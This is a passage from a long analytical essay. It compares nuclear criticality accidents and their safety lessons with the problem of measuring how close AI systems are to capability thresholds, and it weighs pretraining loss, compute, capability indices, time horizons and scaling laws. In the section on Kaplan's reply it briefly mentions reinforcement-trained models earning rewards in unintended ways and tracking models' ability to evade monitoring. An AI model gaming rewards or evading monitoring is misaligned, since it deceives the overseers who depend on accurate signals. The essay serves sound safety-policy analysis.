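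Deposits had in fact formed there too, and the walls had bulged, which made the vessels thicker and less safe. Nobody established why. In May 1997 the two vessels went critical with less than a fifth of the uranium-235 that the design calculations had given as the minimum for criticality. This is the plant accident that comes closest to an unknown threshold. The plant had a calculated value, but it applied to the vessels as designed, and nobody had measured them since.

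### Improvised procedures

The plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, opened in March 1964 to recover uranium from scrap. One job was to wash traces of uranium out of a used solvent, which operators did by shaking it in narrow bottles. In July, when a large amount of solvent had built up, a supervisor allowed an operator to use a much wider mixing vessel instead, provided that the solvent held only traces of uranium. One other operator heard about the arrangement by word of mouth. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method.

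A week later, workers cleaning a blocked evaporator drained a highly concentrated uranium solution into bottles identical to those used for the solvent. They labelled the bottles correctly. The next evening an operator asked whether any solvent needed washing, and his supervisor told him none did. He went ahead anyway, possibly because he wanted an empty bottle, and picked up one that held the concentrated solution. He poured it into the wide vessel and died 49 hours later. Investigators found the bottle's label on the floor near his cart.

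An hour and a half after the accident, two managers went in to drain the vessel. One of them switched off its stirrer, and the liquid changed shape as it settled, which started a second excursion. The alarm from the first was still sounding, so they did not notice the second. Investigators discovered it only because both managers had received much higher radiation doses than their movements could explain.

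The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999 also began with a shortcut. The fuel company JCO had a licence to prepare uranium solution in batches and mix them in tall, narrow columns. Its written procedure already departed from the licence by letting workers dissolve the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The three workers on the job went further than the procedure allowed and poured the solution into a wide vessel with a stirrer, because the columns had a tap close to the floor and were awkward to empty. They poured four batches on the first day and two more the next morning. The vessel went critical near the end of the seventh batch, and two of the three workers later died.

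The workers had in effect made an approach to critical without counting neutrons. They could learn nothing about the seventh batch from six uneventful ones, although a counter beside the vessel would have shown the neutrons multiplying. Specialists could easily have calculated the threshold, but the workers did not know that a quantity of solution that was safe in the columns could go critical in the wide vessel. Their managers and the regulator had not helped, because the licence described a criticality accident as not credible. JCO had no plan for one, and the reaction continued for nearly 20 hours.

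### Errors by experts

Most cases in which people misjudged the threshold itself happened in laboratories and involved specialists. In April 1952, a Los Alamos team was studying a stack of uranium plates by remote control. They had measured two smaller stacks and wanted to add one more plate. Two people independently made an error in calculation, so the team went ahead and the stack went critical. Nobody was near it. The rules required them to plot their measurements first, but they relied on the two calculations instead. The plot would have shown clearly that the larger stack was unsafe.

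A more instructive failure happened at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow in February 1971. Researchers were comparing iron and beryllium as neutron reflectors around a reactor core. In one core, replacing iron with beryllium raised the reactivity, a measure of how far k is above or below 1, by only 0.8 percent. They then built a core with a different arrangement of fuel. Their calculations for it assumed an iron reflector, but the beryllium one was still in place. The supervisor decided that the difference would again be small and that no further calculation was necessary. The difference was about 10 percent. The fuel rods at the edge of the new core, next to the reflector, had no neutron absorber, which probably explains why the choice of reflector mattered so much more.

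The next morning the supervisor began pumping water into the tank, which would bring the core to critical, without waiting for the control operator or the supervising physicist. Nobody had put a neutron source in the core or prepared to plot 1/M as the water rose. The supervisor was talking to a visiting scientist by the tank when they saw a blue glow reflected from the ceiling. The pump kept running for several minutes until someone cut the power at a substation, and by then the core had gone through about 50 bursts. The supervisor and the scientist both received very high doses to their feet.

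Here the threshold was unknown, and the supervisor had guessed it from an experiment on a similar system. An AI developer would be reasoning in much the same way if they measured the effect of a change in one architecture and assumed it would be the same in another.

Two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, had made a comparable guess in April 1968. They had built one assembly during the day and stayed into the evening to build another, identical except for a plastic ball in its hollow centre. The senior specialist expected the ball to make little difference. After the first assembly, they also left the lower half of the reflector too close to the core and did not switch their neutron counter back on. As they lowered the upper half into place, an excursion gave both fatal doses of radiation. Investigators named the position of the lower reflector as the primary cause,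 so the specialists had misjudged the state of the assembly as well as the effect of the ball. One of the laboratory's rules would have covered both mistakes: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical."

In June 1997, an experimenter at the Sarov weapons laboratory tried to rebuild an assembly that had run successfully in 1972. He was working alone and without the required paperwork. He copied one digit of the reflector's outer diameter wrong from the old logbook and built a reflector more than twice as thick as the original, so the 1972 result, though correct, did not apply to his assembly. As he was putting the first of the upper shells in place, it dropped onto the assembly. He saw a flash, left the room and died within three days. The assembly stayed critical for six and a half days, until a crew took it apart by remote control.

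A second accident at the Kurchatov Institute, in May 1971, happened just after a successful measurement. The team was measuring how many fuel rods it took to reach criticality in water at different spacings. Tightly packed rods leave little room for water, and the tightest arrangement needed about seven times as many rods as the most reactive one. The researchers approached the threshold in steps, plotted 1/M, found the critical number for the tight arrangement and shut the assembly down. Four people then went in to look at it.

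The supervisor ordered the tank emptied through a fast valve, although the team had used a slow one after earlier experiments. The sudden flow made the plastic base sag, and the rods came loose and fanned out to nearly the most reactive spacing while water still surrounded them. The assembly went far past critical, and two of the four people died. Nobody had calculated whether the structure was strong enough. The team knew as accurately as possible how many rods would go critical at the tight spacing, but they had loaded enough to be extremely dangerous at a wider one.

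### The lessons and the later fall in accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues found that known physics could explain all 22 plant accidents, and they attributed none to a specialist's faulty calculation. The problems in plants were therefore mostly with the state of the system, whereas wrong predictions of the threshold were more common in experiments. Every plant accident had several causes, and equipment failure was never the only one. This matters for the double contingency principle, which says that no single unlikely failure should be able to cause an accident, because several failures coincided in the plants.

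The reviewers' main practical lesson is that wherever concentrated solutions might end up, plants should use vessels too narrow for the solution to go critical. A wrong log entry or a mixed-up bottle then matters much less. Narrow vessels can still go critical if their walls bulge, as they did at Novosibirsk, or if several stand close together. The reviewers also want staff to pass on important instructions and results in writing, keep track of material that settles in pipes and vessels, and stop work when something looks wrong.

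McLaughlin and colleagues urge managers to punish mistakes less and encourage people to report them. At Mayak in December 1968, a shift supervisor found too much plutonium in a tank and had two operators remove some of the solution with improvised equipment, against the rules. One of them poured it into a wide vessel, which went critical. After the evacuation, the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back into the room alone and set off another excursion while trying to move or empty the vessel. He died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues trace at least one fatal accident to a supervisor's anxiety to fix a process before management found out.

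Around 1960 the Soviet Union and the United States were each having about one plant accident a year, but after the mid-1960s the rate fell to roughly one a decade. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the replacement of wide vessels, full-time criticality specialists and closer attention from managers. Nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes before the first accident, because wide vessels allowed higher production, and by 1968 plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. Specialists began publishing collections of critical-mass data in the late 1950s, and national standards followed in the mid-1960s. The NCSD Education Committee also credits better hazard assessments, stronger oversight and the sharing of lessons between sites.

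These explanations are plausible, but the changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed. Most accidents also happened when Cold War production was at its height. The published counts do not divide accidents by the amount of material handled, so lower production may account for part of the fall in accidents. Better knowledge of thresholds clearly helped designers choose safe vessels and limits, but several other measures were meant to catch or tolerate human error.

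Expertise may also fade as accidents become rare. DNFSB, the independent board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, describes in *Preventing Accidents Involving Nuclear Chain Reactions that can be Fatal to Workers* how it pressed the Department of Energy to develop its capacity for critical experiments so that specialists would keep their skills.

### What is missing from the record

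The list of 60 is probably incomplete. The 1989 edition of the Los Alamos review described only eight process-plant accidents, while the current one describes 22. The 14 additions are Tokaimura and 13 Russian accidents that became public through cooperation after the Cold War. All 22 happened in Russia, the United States, Britain or Japan. The review also leaves out excursions in large power reactors. A US Atomic Energy Commission table, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, attributes a May 1967 excursion at Los Alamos to improper procedures, but that excursion is not among the 60.

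Small excursions could easily escape notice in a plant without alarms. The 1953 accident at Mayak was discovered only because a man fell ill, and the second excursion at Wood River Junction was discovered only because of two puzzling radiation doses. Investigators of the listed accidents seldom recorded what the operators had been thinking, and McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that drawing lessons from the accidents was therefore partly subjective.

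The record also contains few figures for operations that went well. One exception is Lady Godiva, a Los Alamos machine that produced well over a thousand controlled bursts and had two accidents. For most plants and laboratories there is no such total, so there is no way to calculate how often a given practice led to an accident.

The record contains almost no near misses, and a 1970 accident at Windscale in England suggests how many there may have been. Solvent had been trapped in a vessel, probably for months and perhaps for as long as two years. Each batch of plutonium solution that passed through left a little more plutonium in the solvent, while occasional acid washes removed some of it. The amount may have risen towards the threshold and fallen back several times before the vessel went critical, for less than ten seconds. Any earlier approaches left no trace, and the staff had believed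 the process was under very effective control.

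## Which measurement could say how close an AI system is to a threshold

A criticality engineer can use one number, k, for every design. Physics fixes its threshold at 1, so nobody had to choose a value.

AI developers have no such number, but they have four measures that someone might use in its place.

| Measure | What it measures | When a developer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in training | Before training starts |
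| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | During pretraining |
| Capability index | Many benchmark scores, combined | Once the model can attempt the tasks |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time | Once the model can attempt the tasks |

The last column matters because a developer who wants to stop short of a threshold needs the measurement early, but an index score or a time horizon describes a model that already exists.

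### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to calculate. Training a standard transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can work this out before buying chips, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

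Lawmakers have used compute for these reasons. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Lawmakers use these figures to decide which developers have extra duties, but nobody has shown that a particular danger begins at either one.

Developers also keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute as algorithms and training data improve. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that these include models that advanced the frontier. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models every year. It is especially uninformative about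 a new architecture, since developers usually adopt one to get more out of the same compute.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

Pretraining loss measures a result of training rather than an input to it. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, in which a network learns to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. If so, loss tracks their common cause, and would continue to even if AI systems took over most of the research.

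Loss has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it still closely follows the performance people perceive in practice.

OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has tested them on internal code kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The right-hand column converts them to perplexity.

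| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki says of these abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He can extend the loss curve much as an experimenter extends a 1/M plot to zero, but unlike the experimenter, who knows what will happen at zero, he can't tell what the models at the end of the curve will be able to do.

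He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow. In December he told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point".

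Pachocki named four difficulties with his own proposal: loss is hard to compare between developers, is detached from evaluations that people can act on, and leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value it can reach. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists these four and adds others.

Models' losses are hard to compare partly because developers cut text into fragments differently. Suppose one model's software cuts a file into 100 fragments and the model has an average loss of 0.90 per fragment, for a total of 90. A second model predicts the whole file equally well, but its software cuts the file into 130 fragments, so its average loss is 90/130, or 0.69. The second model is no better than the first, yet it appears to have entered Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes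 "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove that distortion. The developers would still need to test on the same text, and each now tests on its own private code. They could create a shared test set, but all of them would have to keep it out of their training data.

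The floor is a problem because no model can reach a loss of zero. A programmer could have chosen any of several names for a variable, for instance, and even a perfect model can't always predict which one. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable in this way, so it is unclear whether a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is a small part of the possible improvement or most of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link the value of 0.76 to new mathematics only after a model had produced the mathematics. A developer can't use the scale to determine in advance where a threshold for cyberattacks or biology lies, and abilities may not appear at a consistent loss at all.

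Supporters reply that a limit can be useful without marking the point of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wants every leading developer to publish its losses, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same developer. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, isn't sure perplexity is the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration. Larsen and colleagues, who study AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, conclude that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other proposals for slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger scheme.

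These replies are reasonable, but they defend a different use of the measure, as a pacing limit. A pacing limit has to be a number that developers can observe and that roughly follows general ability. Developers who adopted one would be like nuclear experimenters who agreed to stop adding material at a certain weight until they had better instruments, without knowing the critical mass.

### The change in OpenAI's loss in 2026

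*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and between four and five months at the later one.

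With so few models, the result depends on how the analyst draws the trend lines. METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

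The cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and could apply two years of research at once when it solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same terms. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

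The explanation matters for predicting when a model will reach a limit, because a backlog of delayed improvements would run out but a lasting increase in the pace of research would not. There are too few data to show which explanation is correct.

METR's researchers looked for a break at the same time in two other measures of ability, a capability index from the research group Epoch AI and one of their own, and found none. In a note on December 5, they suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs, as well as in loss. A model that can reason productively for many pages may do much better on benchmarks even if its loss has barely changed. They also suggested that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their performance comes from each factor.

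Before OpenAI's loss began to drop steeply, it had stayed nearly flat while ability accelerated. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Measured ability was speeding up over much of that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend curves on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. The best fit was two separate lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. When the loss did drop steeply, the indices showed no matching change. If loss and the indices both tracked the distance to a threshold, they should have moved together.

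### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss "an excellent research tool", good for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. His main aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit meant to do that.

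The first is that loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
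| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering. Both models have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15.5 and 22 points higher. By comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index, although the two indices are not directly comparable. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

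A loss limit could even rule out the wrong model. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit of, say, 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Anthropic built the index partly from private tests, so outsiders can't recompute these scores. But Epoch AI used different data and found a similar jump in reasoning models. The table also gives some support to Pachocki's view, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. Loss may be a fair guide to ability among models with similar later training, but it fails when that training changes, as it did from 2024.

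The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could game a loss limit. They normally want a low loss and have no reason to distort it, but a limit would reward them for a high one. They could change the training or the test format to raise the loss without making the model weaker. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Kaplan thinks developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model built without the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think loss is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

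The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can learn to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, each a kind of task with its own scoring, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also highlights Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, so they might be ready to move faster once it was lifted.

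Kaplan would still track loss, along with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on the subject include no outside checks.

Of these measures, the speed-up of AI research is the closest equivalent to k, because Anthropic uses it to define one of its thresholds, a doubling in the pace of progress. But Anthropic chose the factor of two, and no natural change occurs at that point. Measuring the speed-up also requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.

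### Capability indices

A capability index is meant to solve the problem that any single benchmark is too easy for some models and too hard for others. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have sat different tests. In the version that Epoch AI sets out for a related index of mathematics, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

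1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a question with a = 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher the chance is 88 percent, and if it is 2 units lower, 12 percent. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the recorded answers, so that two models can share a scale even if they have only some questions in common.

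The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, in line with its main index. A different pair of numbers would have worked as well, and a score of 150 doesn't mark any particular change in a model.

The scores are also uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. If regulators set a limit at 155, they could not tell from these figures whether either model had passed it.

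An index also averages over abilities that can develop separately. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A model's skill at planning a biological attack could likewise improve faster or more slowly than its overall score.

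Developers who extend an index with private tests can cover more abilities, but outsiders can't compare the results. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, most of the models come from public data and most of the benchmarks are internal. The two sets of data overlap so little that Anthropic's scores don't correspond directly to the public ones.

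### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a unit that people can understand, minutes or hours of skilled human work. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do each one. They then have a model attempt the tasks, fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

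In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while the best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because human experts have to spend days on a task to time it.

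The human times are another source of error. METR's original analysis treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size in the newest result, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

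So the time horizon is a better guide to the speed of progress than to a model's position at a given moment, which is what someone who wants to stop short of a threshold needs to know. At the current rate of doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

Even an exact horizon would not establish how dangerous a model is, because some attacks need more reliability than others. If two attackers use models with the same horizon, and each attempt at a task has an independent 50 percent chance of success, an attacker who needs one success in five tries will succeed 97 percent of the time. An attacker who has to complete ten such tasks in a row without a mistake will succeed about once in a thousand tries. METR's tasks also provide little evidence about abilities outside software, and no published horizon marks where OpenAI's Critical level or any other company's threshold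 begins.

### Users, tools and defences

All four yardsticks describe a model, but whether a capability is dangerous also depends on who uses the model. Companies often write their thresholds to account for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, at a level that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Such a threshold depends on the user's skill and the safeguards as well as the model.

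The Forum's technical report describes a test that takes the user into account. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose that 5 percent of novices succeed without the model and 25 percent with it, while experts go from 80 to 82 percent. The model adds 20 percentage points for novices and 2 for experts, though its loss and index score are the same in both trials.

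Tools change the result too. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, as letting it apply the knowledge. Developers can improve the harness without changing the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore made two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, covering software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The lower forecast assumed little effort on tools, prompts and supporting software, and the higher one assumed that developers had optimised them. Users can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which Pachocki notes can greatly improve the answers without lowering the model's loss.

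Defences can instead move a model further from a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to hardened real-world systems, which their owners keep repairing. If the owners fix every flaw that a model could have exploited, the model may no longer be able to do what the threshold describes, even though its scores have not changed. It could regain the ability when somebody installs new software with new flaws.

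An engineer can recalculate k when the surroundings change. The nearest equivalent for AI is to run the trial again with the new users, tools and defences. Each trial needs a working model and covers only the combination the evaluators thought to test.

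## How well small models predict larger models and new architectures

Engineers can learn about a large plutonium assembly from a small one because neutrons behave the same way in both. AI developers have no comparable theory, but they have found that loss falls in a regular pattern as models grow, and they use this pattern to plan large training runs. To use it to find a dangerous capability, a developer would have to predict a large model's loss from small models and then work out what a model with that loss can do. For a new architecture, they would have to do both before anyone had trained a full-size model with it.

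### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained. The most widely used version, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also adopt, is

L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here L is the pretraining loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of fragments of training text. The constant ε is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and η/d^κ is the extra loss from limited text. The constants ζ and η scale these two terms, and the exponents ι and κ set how fast they shrink as p and d grow. Researchers have to estimate all five constants from data.

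Suppose both exponents are 0.5, so the two penalties halve when parameters and text each grow fourfold. A researcher trains three small models, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, and extends the pattern in their losses to larger models. The numbers below are invented. In the right-hand column, slightly poor training settings raise the third model's loss by 0.04.

| Parameters | Loss, all models well tuned | Loss, third model badly tuned |
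|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 4 million | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 16 million | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| 64 million | 2.20 (predicted) | 2.28 (predicted) |
| 256 million | 2.10 (predicted) | 2.21 (predicted) |
| No limit | 2.00 (predicted) | 2.15 (predicted) |

In the middle column the loss falls by 0.80 and then 0.40, so the researcher expects further falls of 0.20 and 0.10 and a floor of 2.00. Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so each step takes 16 times as much compute as the last, and the three small runs together use less than half a percent as much as the largest one.

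In the right-hand column, an error of 0.04 grows to about 0.15 by the last row. The predicted losses are too high, so the real large model would be better than the researcher expected, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If the 4-million-parameter model had been the badly tuned one, the predictions would have been too low.

### The 2020 and 2022 laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls predictably as model size, training text and compute grow over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers with more compute should use it mainly to add parameters, and should increase the amount of text much more slowly. Developers followed this advice, so several early large models had too little training text for their size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so a developer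 with 100 times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

Later researchers traced the conflict to choices of method, including whether to count the parameters that represent each text fragment, how slowly to start training, and whether to tune settings separately for each model size. These choices affect small models most.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much compute the 2020 advice would waste if the 2022 law were exactly right. Within the range of sizes that Kaplan's team tested, following either law gives nearly the same efficiency. The difference grows at larger scales, although the 2020 advice still requires less than ten times as much compute over much of the range developers use today. Kaplan's team therefore could not easily have noticed the error from its own data.

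By 2025 many specialists had given up on using very small models to predict larger ones. A survey that year found that many published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that scaling laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

### Laws fitted on very small models

Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University think most of this unreliability comes from poor tuning. Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. They trained more than 3,800 models with randomly chosen settings, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 and 134 million, and tested the final predictions at 268 million.

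They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could not see a scaling law. With 16, the pattern was still too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but gave poor predictions. They got an accurate law only with 256.

Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28 percent chance of finding one that close for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. If the researcher then compared the best of four at each size, the difference would partly reflect luck in which settings were tried.

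Other choices mattered less for whether a law appeared. The team counted parameters in six ways, and all six gave a reasonable law. Tuning separately for each combination of size and text halved the squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, a common practice, cut the error by 98 percent.

These results support part of the second premise. A researcher can find a regularity in models that train in under an hour on a single chip and use it to make predictions about a model eight times as large as the largest one in the fit. But the team also found that the predictions become unreliable at sizes further from the data. They made several independent estimates of the same law, each from 128 runs at four sizes. The estimates agreed well near the data but diverged further out, because their values for the irreducible error varied widely.

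A model with 100 billion parameters is about 3,000 times as large as the biggest model in the team's fits. Leading developers can fit their scaling laws on much larger models, so they don't have to extrapolate as far. But they still extrapolate much further than the class at Sandia, which made its first prediction with about 85 percent of the critical loading already in place.

### Where to place normalisation layers

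Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. The original 2017 design put them after each main step of the calculation (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved them before each step (pre-norm) to make training more stable. A 2019 study recommended pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. In 2020 a theoretical analysis settled the question by explaining why pre-norm helps at the start of training.

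The team trained 128 pre-norm models at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and 511, 512 and 128 post-norm models at those sizes, respectively. Training them all used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. For each design, the team fitted a law to the two smaller sizes and checked it at the largest.

Pre-norm did better over the range the team tested. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size and improved only slightly as the models grew. Beyond that range, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm eventually if the team let each design have its own irreducible error, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs had the same one. They recommended pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the laws were most reliable.

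The case shows that careful small experiments can compare two designs cheaply and reveal a practical difficulty, such as sensitive tuning, before anyone pays for a large run. But the team already knew the accepted answer, and the two designs are both transformers that differ in one detail. The team also asked only which design was better, which is easier to answer than how good a model will be at a given size. A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold needs that second estimate, and a wrong guess about the irreducible error would directly affect it.

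Another small-scale study points to a different conclusion about how this change scales. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements to the transformer at once, including changes to the placement and type of normalisation, and found almost no difference in how fast loss fell with compute. Because they tested the changes together and tuned mainly the learning rate, the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much a conclusion about scaling can depend on the experiment.

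### From loss to benchmark scores

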